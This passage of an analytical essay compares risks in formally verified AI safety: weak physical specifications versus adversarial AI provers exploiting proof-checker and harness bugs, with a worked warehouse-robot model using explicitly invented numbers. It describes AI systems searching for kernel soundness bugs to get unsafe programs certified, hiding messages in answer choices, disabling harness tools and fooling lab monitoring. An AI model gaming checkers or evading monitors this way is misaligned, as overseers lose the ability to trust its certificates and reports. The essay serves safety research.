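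The test could also have a world-model error. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells. If the model included the surface proteins but not their sugars, the test could classify influenza as unable to infect people. Adding the sugars would fix that omission, but to avoid similar ones, biologists would have to know every other route of infection.

**A list of forbidden DNA sequences** avoids the need to predict harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" as an example of a simpler task that could be useful soon. The proof would concern only the machine and the list, so it would need little biology. The specification is weak because it allows the machine to make any pathogen not on the list.

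Omohundro says the proposal meant a list of permitted sequences. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would refuse to make anything unsigned. This would block unknown pathogens by default, but researchers would have to wait for approval whenever they wanted a new sequence.

A DNA synthesis machine that refuses only listed sequences will make a dangerous one that nobody thought to list, while a machine that makes only listed sequences will refuse it. So physical specifications don't have to be weak against unforeseen hazards, as long as people can list everything they want to allow. That is easier for DNA orders than for a robot among people, because the robot's acceptable movements are too varied to approve one by one.

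The list of permitted sequences still depends on the board's judgement. If the board signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it even though the proof is correct. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say that the problem has moved again, to a committee. But biosafety committees already make such judgements, and the proof would stop other people from bypassing them.

### Proofs about hardware

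A permitted list gives no protection if the buyer can rewire the machine. Dickson asks how a customer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Checking this could mean taking the machine apart, and a customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection.

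*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, and accepts that the hardware must also resist tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. Without the keys, a synthesizer could no longer confirm that a sequence was approved, so it would not make anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues list other properties of this kind. A computer could be provably impossible to log into without the right credentials. An AI chip could stop working outside a permitted area, after a certain date, or when someone sends a shutdown signal. None of these properties requires a definition of harm, so they avoid one source of weak specifications. But they also guarantee less, since a chip that works only inside a permitted building can still run a dangerous program there.

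World models can also be wrong about hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so often that electrical disturbance changes bits in a neighbouring row. A proof doesn't cover this attack if it assumes that stored values change only when a program writes to them. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs down to the physics of each component, which would remove some of these errors but require far more detailed models.

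### Forbidding more than necessary

If engineers can't describe exactly which actions are dangerous, they can forbid a larger set that includes all the dangerous ones. Meeting such a specification is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so the system will also refuse some harmless actions.

Engineers can treat uncertainty about the world in a similar way, by using a set of models instead of one. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in every model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which nobody can predict accurately. The company doesn't need to know where a worker will walk if its proof covers every path the worker could take.

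A specification that allows for moving people makes the robot brake sooner. On the damp floor described earlier, the robot had to start braking 0.64 metres from a motionless person, and it took about 0.51 seconds to slow from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. If people may walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s, a person can cover another 0.77 metres in that time, so the robot must brake from about 1.4 metres. If people may run at 5 m/s, the distance is 3.2 metres. If someone may step out from behind any shelf, the robot has to slow down at every corner.

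Checking a robot against a larger set of world models protects against errors in those models, but it doesn't fill gaps in the specification. For example, including more paths that a worker might take doesn't add a missing rule about falling crates. The set can also become so large that the robot is safe in every model only if it stays parked.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design that needs less caution. It has an advanced controller, which may be an AI system, and a simple backup. Before each move, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next couple of steps. If not, the backup takes over now. The proof has to cover only a short period, which answers Dickson's objection that guarantees may be possible only over short periods.

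This works only if the backup is safe. The robot's obvious backup is to brake hard, but hard braking threw the crate onto someone's foot. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that self-driving cars can't simply switch off in traffic.

A rule that is conservative about one danger can also increase another, as happened with the Airbus A320. Its designers wanted to prevent the spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow the aircraft on the runway, from operating fully in the air. The computers therefore allowed full operation only after signs of a landing, such as enough weight on both main landing gear legs. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a tailwind, and one leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. The spoilers and reverse thrust started working only after the second leg came down. The plane ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

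The computers had done what the specification required. Its designers had replaced "the aircraft has landed" with measurements that usually indicate a landing but failed to do so under unusual conditions. A machine-checked proof that the software followed its specification would not have prevented the accident.

Another precaution limits how much an AI system can communicate. When several answers are acceptable, a system could hide a message in its choice among them. A choice among 1,024 acceptable answers could carry 10 bits, and 1,000 such choices could carry a long paragraph. The proposed remedy is to require a proof that the system's answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

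A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology, or the cautious model of psychology it would need. Allowing only unique answers avoids both tasks, because the system then cannot choose words that manipulate people, but this works only for problems with a single provable answer. The reader also asked what share of economically valuable work such problems make up, which is still unclear.

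### What people have tried

ARIA's *Funded projects* gives a budget of £59 million for the Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient. Its applications focus first on cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

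The change began in 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that building specialised ones was no longer the best use of the money. The programme that Ammann now directs has also cancelled its plan to build a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical adviser.

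The change is poor evidence for the critics, because neither reason for it was that physical specifications had turned out to be too weak. The programme's intended applications still include electrical grids and other physical systems. But because it is starting with software, we may learn less from it about physical specifications before it ends.

According to ARIA, its theory teams are developing languages for cautious world models and for specifications that include probabilities. Some projects have finished, while others continue, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Ammann's example of a rule these languages should express is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the warehouse, this would mean comparing the robot with one that stays switched off, though the company would still have to say what counts as harm.

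The programme's tools for writing specifications are also meant to draw out requirements that people know from experience but have never written down. An AI assistant could show the warehouse's safety officer scenes that the specification permits and ask whether any look dangerous. If the model included crates, one of those scenes might well show a crate falling. Dickson doubted that AI would help with modelling and specification as much as with proofs. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, but the error rates for unreviewed translations of mathematics suggest that people will still have to check that the statements being proved are the ones they intended.

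No one seems to have compared a published specification from the programme with the accident record of a working physical system yet. The 2016 work on ground robots is a smaller example of strengthening specifications, since passive friendly safety rules out some collisions that passive safety allows. The version for a limited field of view corrects the world model instead. The researchers reached these definitions by analysis, not by studying injuries. All the definitions concern collisions, so a robot could drop its crate and still satisfy every one.

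People sometimes cite Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as evidence that simple models can be good enough. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest part to model, with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that this model has no proven limit on its error. The robot's wins therefore don't show that a simple model would be accurate in the rare cases that matter for safety.

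### Has anyone measured the weakness?

The claim that specifications of physical safety are systematically weak rests on argument and examples. Nobody seems to have counted how many in a large set require too little and how many require too much.

Theory doesn't settle whether specifications of physical safety can be strengthened, either. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports a proof in progress that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. If the proof holds, no known algorithm could solve the hardest cases efficiently, but people routinely solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems. The proof also wouldn't show whether a particular specification is too weak or too strong.

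The closest measurement comes from software. In the survey of zero-knowledge systems, 95 of the 99 circuit faults were equations that were not strict enough. But the survey counted security vulnerabilities, and a circuit that is too strict usually rejects honest users instead of letting in attackers. The survey would therefore have found mostly weak specifications even if overly strict ones were equally common.

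Engineering history gives some reason for optimism. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade once engineers understood the theory better. But engineers learned partly from the collapses, and nobody was searching for designs that met the rules but would still collapse.

Someone could test the claim by collecting reports of accidents involving machines with written safety specifications. For each accident, an investigator would ask whether the specification had forbidden it, permitted it, or depended on a model in which it could not happen. This would separate failures to follow the specification from specification errors and world-model errors. To find out whether specifications are more often too permissive or too strict, the investigator would also need a record of the harmless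 actions they had prevented, which accident reports don't contain.

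## How do the two risks compare when the prover is searching for a way through?

Without such records, comparing the risks from specification errors and checker errors requires a model with invented numbers. The model can show what determines which risk is larger and how much a number would have to change to reverse the ranking, but it can't estimate the real risk to a warehouse worker.

### Adding up the errors

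As before, write c, h, s and w for the chances that an accepted certificate misleads through the checker, the harness, the specification and the world model. If a robot has a certificate and is still unsafe, at least one of these went wrong, so

P(unsafe, given an accepted certificate) ≤ c + h + s + w.

The bound holds even if the errors are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this calculation the "sum of doubts". They no longer recommend it for large safety arguments, because doubts add up across levels until almost no confidence remains. It suits a short argument whose four parts must all hold.

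If two checkers of the same proof have independent faults, the doubts about them multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow for doubt about that independence. In their example, an engineer is 95% confident in a program's tests and 90% confident in an automated analysis of its code. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the joint doubt is 0.5%. But if the engineer is only 90% sure that the two methods are independent enough, their very cautious formula lowers the overall confidence to about 89.5%, less than the tests alone provided.

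### Why honest use understates the risk

A control program that violates the formal theorem can get a certificate only through an error in the checker or the harness. Leave the harness aside for a moment. Let f be the share of submitted programs that violate the theorem, and e the chance that such a program gets past the checker anyway. Suppose also that every program that satisfies the theorem gets an honest proof. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted certificate rests on a checker error is

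c = f·e / (f·e + 1 − f).

When authors are honest, e is tiny because they would have to hit an obscure bug by accident. Their f is also small because people mostly try to prove things that are true. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects anecdotes about mistaken proofs, finds that published proofs are often wrong, though the theorems are usually right. It cites a remark by Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong.

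A prover that searches for any way to get accepted raises both e, the chance that the checker accepts a program that violates the theorem, and c, the chance that an accepted program violates it. Suppose half of the submitted programs violate the theorem. If e is one in a million, c is also about one in a million. If the prover has a 5% chance of knowing a usable bug, e is 5% and c is 4.8%. If 99% of the programs violate the theorem, the same 5% makes c about 83%, because few honest proofs are submitted. The kernel could be identical in all three cases. Its clean record with honest users is weak evidence about e, because those users never tried the inputs that a searching prover would choose.

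### The warehouse robot with invented numbers

Suppose a certifier receives 20,000 control programs for warehouse robots, each with its own site and specification. Half satisfy their theorem and half violate it. For simplicity, count every violation as unsafe. The other assumptions are:

- Among the programs that satisfy the theorem, 3% present a hazard that the specification omits, and 1% are unsafe because the world model is wrong. (The 3% is the rate of weak statements in the audit of reviewed mathematics, borrowed because nobody has measured it for warehouses.)
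- An ordinary prover gets a false theorem past the kernel one time in a million, and past the harness one time in 100,000.
- A searching prover has a 5% chance of knowing a usable kernel bug and a 0.5% chance of knowing a usable harness fault.
- Against two verified checkers, it has a 1% chance of being able to fool each one separately, and a 0.1% chance of knowing a fault that they share.

The last assumption needs a formula for combining the checkers. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses C + (1 − C) × P₁ × P₂ for a two-part safety system, where C covers the causes of failure the parts share. Here that gives 0.1% + 99.9% × 1% × 1%, or about 0.11%, nearly all of it from the shared fault.

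In the final case, every specification also omits falling crates, and 40% of the programs that satisfy the theorem brake hard enough to throw one. That 40% replaces the 3%. The table gives the average number of misleading certificates from each source:

| Case | Checker | Harness | Specification | World model | Share of certificates that mislead, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prover, one kernel | 0.01 | 0.1 | 300 | 100 | 4.0% |
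| Searching prover, one kernel | 500 | 50 | 300 | 100 | 9.0% |
| Searching prover, two verified checkers | 11 | 50 | 300 | 100 | 4.6% |
| Searching prover, two verified checkers, crates omitted | 11 | 50 | 4,000 | 100 | 41% |

With an ordinary prover, the specification is the largest risk, and a better kernel would be a waste of money. When the prover searches for a way through, a single kernel becomes the largest risk. With two verified checkers, the specification is again the largest risk, and the harness is a bigger risk than the checkers. When the specifications omit crates, even a perfect kernel would prevent only 11 of about 4,160 misleading certificates.

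Some evidence suggests that the harness is the weaker part once the checkers are verified. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers. When Philipp tested it with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the harness, the tools that enforced the surrounding process, let attacks through in six places. Philipp fixed these gaps, but the tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

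The ranking depends on the mix of good and bad programs submitted as well as the quality of the checkers. With equal numbers of each, checker error becomes the larger risk when the prover's chance of fooling the checkers exceeds 3%. If only 200 of the 20,000 programs satisfy the theorem, that threshold falls to about 0.03%. Even with two verified checkers, checker errors would then produce about 22 misleading certificates and harness errors about 99, compared with only 6 from specification errors. The certifier could reduce the checker and harness totals by first running every program in a simulator and rejecting those that hit people. Ordinary testing therefore makes an accepted proof more trustworthy, even though the kernel doesn't use the test results.

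The table is also based on the assumption that searching doesn't affect the specification column, which is reasonable only if the prover writes nothing but proofs. If the same AI system also designs the control programs, and hard braking lets a robot deliver more crates, the share of programs that throw crates could rise from 40% towards 100%, even if every proof is valid.

### Scope, detection, repair and reuse

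A count of misleading certificates gives them all equal weight. But a prover that exploits a soundness bug in the checker could get a robot with no brakes certified, whereas a robot whose specification omits crates still has to slow down near people. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighting the chance that a safety argument is wrong by the risk that would follow. With two verified checkers, the 11 certificates from checker errors would have to be about 27 times as harmful, on average, as the 300 from weak specifications for the total harm to be equal. That is possible if the 300 involve only minor injuries, such as bruised feet. But a weak specification can also allow the robot without brakes, because if a bad definition makes "contact" impossible, the theorem holds for that robot too.

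Checker errors are easier to recognise than specification errors. One file containing a proof of False that the kernel accepts is enough to show that the kernel is unsound, and anyone can run the file. There is no such test for a missing hazard, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare with the specification. But someone has to produce the file first. A prover that had found a bug could avoid proving False and use the bug only to prove plausible theorems about robots, and those certificates would look like all the others.

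After developers repair a kernel, a company can recheck its stored proofs, and those that didn't rely on the bug still pass. Repairing a specification is more work because every old certificate proves a weaker theorem than the company now needs. The company needs new proofs, and some robots won't satisfy the stronger theorem and will need redesigning. AI provers make the new proofs easier to produce, but they don't make the physical changes a robot may need, such as gentler brakes.

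Reuse affects how the failures cluster. The 500 misleading certificates in the table are an average. In 19 cases out of 20, the searching prover has no kernel bug it can use, and the number is zero. In the other case it is 10,000, at thousands of sites on the same day. The 300 weak specifications are scattered, and companies can learn from each other's accidents. The rare joint failure may therefore be worse than the average suggests for a society worried about catastrophe. But specifications can also fail together if they are shared. If a regulator wrote one standard specification for warehouse robots, every warehouse robot in the country would share its omissions.

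### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Engineers faced this question long before AI provers. Regulators want the chance of a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be around one in a billion per flight hour, and one calculation found that a test to confirm such a rate could take 114,000 years. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, builds on a proposal by Bev Littlewood to estimate a different quantity, the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. Perfect software can't fail, so even if imperfect software always failed,

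P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect).

Rushby ranks the ways a proof can mislead as evidence of perfection. Errors in writing the formal statement come first, and gaps in what the proof covers come second. Unsoundness of the proof tool is "a distant third", because Rushby knew of no false claim from such a tool that had reached wider use. He would allow a total chance of error of about one in 10,000, with about one in 100,000 of that assigned to unsound tools.

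The ranking rests on personal experience, as Rushby acknowledges, and on engineers who wanted their proofs to be right. It also leaves out wrong requirements, a large part of what this comparison counts as specification error. Rushby says they seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but excludes them because they call the whole safety argument into question, not just the proof. Including them would put specification error even further ahead.

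Both of Rushby's targets look hard to meet when the prover is searching. The two verified checkers in the invented example exceed his allowance for unsound tools by a factor of about 100. He thought careful challenges could reduce the chance of a faulty formal statement to about one in 10,000, but the 3% rate from reviewed mathematics is 300 times as high. His estimate was for short specifications of simple backup systems, which should have a rate below 3%.

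For checkers, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* suggests using the operating record of similar earlier systems. In Lean's case, every version before 4.32.2 had the Collatz bug, so none of those kernels was perfect. Assuming that imperfect software always fails would have been far too pessimistic for the honest mathematicians who used them, but about right for a prover capable of finding the bug.

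A certifier could also estimate e directly by having the strongest available models search for a way through. If they find nothing after a large effort, provers of similar ability probably won't either. The estimate would hold only until a better model appeared, which in 2026 could be within a few weeks.

The estimate is still difficult with two checkers. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the chance that one part of a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion by the chance that the other part is imperfect. But a prover doesn't choose its occasions at random, and the Collatz file combined one bug in each of two kernels. The product in the invented example therefore assumes that the two checkers' exploitable faults are independent, and the shared term has to cover every way they aren't. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2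 system* that, even without an adversary, an assessor's beliefs about the two parts are usually related, which makes the estimate hard. Littlewood and Rushby write that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they have little idea what values assessors would choose.

Specifications and world models pose a different difficulty. On 12 May 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the plane rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the plane treated any roll that fast as faulty data, so it triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers required, but the requirement was a poor way to detect the fault. They conclude that such a requirement shouldn't be thought of as "perfect", because it matches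 reality better on some occasions than on others, and that people should instead measure how often it fails. A company can do that for common hazards, but it will have few observations of rare ones, and a designer searching for a way through may make a rare situation common.

Some critics doubt that such numbers are useful. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test in which Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway lowered the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%. Under one published method, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A company using that method could have missed almost every hazard and seen little change in its confidence figure. Adding up the doubts avoids this fault because a 99.99% doubt about the hazard list leaves no confidence in the system's safety. The invented figures above are useful for finding thresholds, but the 4.6%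 is not an estimate of any real risk.

### The best case for each side

People who worry most about checkers can argue that the prover attacks the checker but doesn't have to be involved in writing the specification. In the comments on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, one Lean user describes writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that they contain only the user's own, hopefully random, mistakes. By contrast, a single kernel bug would let the prover forge any certificate. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* adds that a model trained until it can defeat both Lean's kernel and the lab's monitoring could probably fool many people as well, in which case the damage would go beyond the certificates.

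This argument is convincing for a certifier with one unverified kernel. It is weaker when a false proof has to pass several checkers, especially if defenders have already used the same AI models to search those checkers for bugs.

The case for worrying more about specifications is that they remain a problem after all of this work. A company can use more computing power to recheck a proof, but not to find a requirement it forgot to write down. Every new machine needs a new specification, while one verified checker works for all of them. And when an AI system designs the machine as well as proving the theorem, a more capable system will be better at finding designs that the specification allows but the company didn't intend.

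However, some specifications are short, stable and widely used, such as memory safety, which many researchers have studied. For such a property, s may be well below 0.1%, and checker error could be the larger risk even with good checkers. Specification error also matters less when people design the system and a prover only supplies the proofs, because nobody is searching for gaps in the specification. The argument that specification error is the larger risk is strongest for complicated physical systems designed by AI, where nobody has measured s.

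### Does verifying a checker only rename the error?

Someone could object that the table's columns aren't stable. Before con-leche, people asked whether the code of Lean's kernel was right. Con-leche comes with a theorem about its code, so they now have to ask whether the theorem covers enough. That is a question about a specification, so part of the checker error seems to have moved to the specification column.

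An early version of one of Philipp's checkers, for example, passed verification. In a test, someone swapped the commands that end the program after it accepts or rejects a certificate. The altered program also passed, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate, because the theorem covered the decision but not the message. Anyone who relied on the message would see this as a checker error, while anyone who read the theorem would see a specification error. Philipp then extended the verification so that a program with swapped commands would fail it. Philipp also found a solver that produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input, which is just as hard to classify.

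The objection is right about the labels, but it doesn't affect the total. A fault adds the same amount to c + h + s + w whichever term it is counted under, and counting it twice only makes the bound more conservative. Verifying a checker is still useful. Con-leche's theorem is short, logicians broadly agree on what it should state, and every user relies on the same one. If it were too weak to prevent contradictions, one accepted proof of False would expose it. The warehouse's specification has none of these advantages. Trying to prove the theorem also finds ordinary bugs. De Moura says that the attempt to finish verifying lean4lean would have uncovered the Collatz bug.

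Verification can't remove every assumption. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that people must still believe that the theory behind a safety proof is sound. Trust in Philipp's checkers ultimately rests on the kernel of Isabelle, a few other tools, and a person who reviews the specifications. Philipp notes that "a wrong specification can be frozen," because the system stops the AI agents from editing what that person has approved.

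The unstable boundary between specification errors and checker errors matters most when a checker and the system it certifies depend on the same formal model. Suppose the company verified its checker and the robot's control program down to machine code, using one model of a processor for both. A mistake in that model could undermine both the checker and the robot's safety theorem. Adding a second checker on the same kind of processor would help little, but running one on a different kind would at least protect the check.
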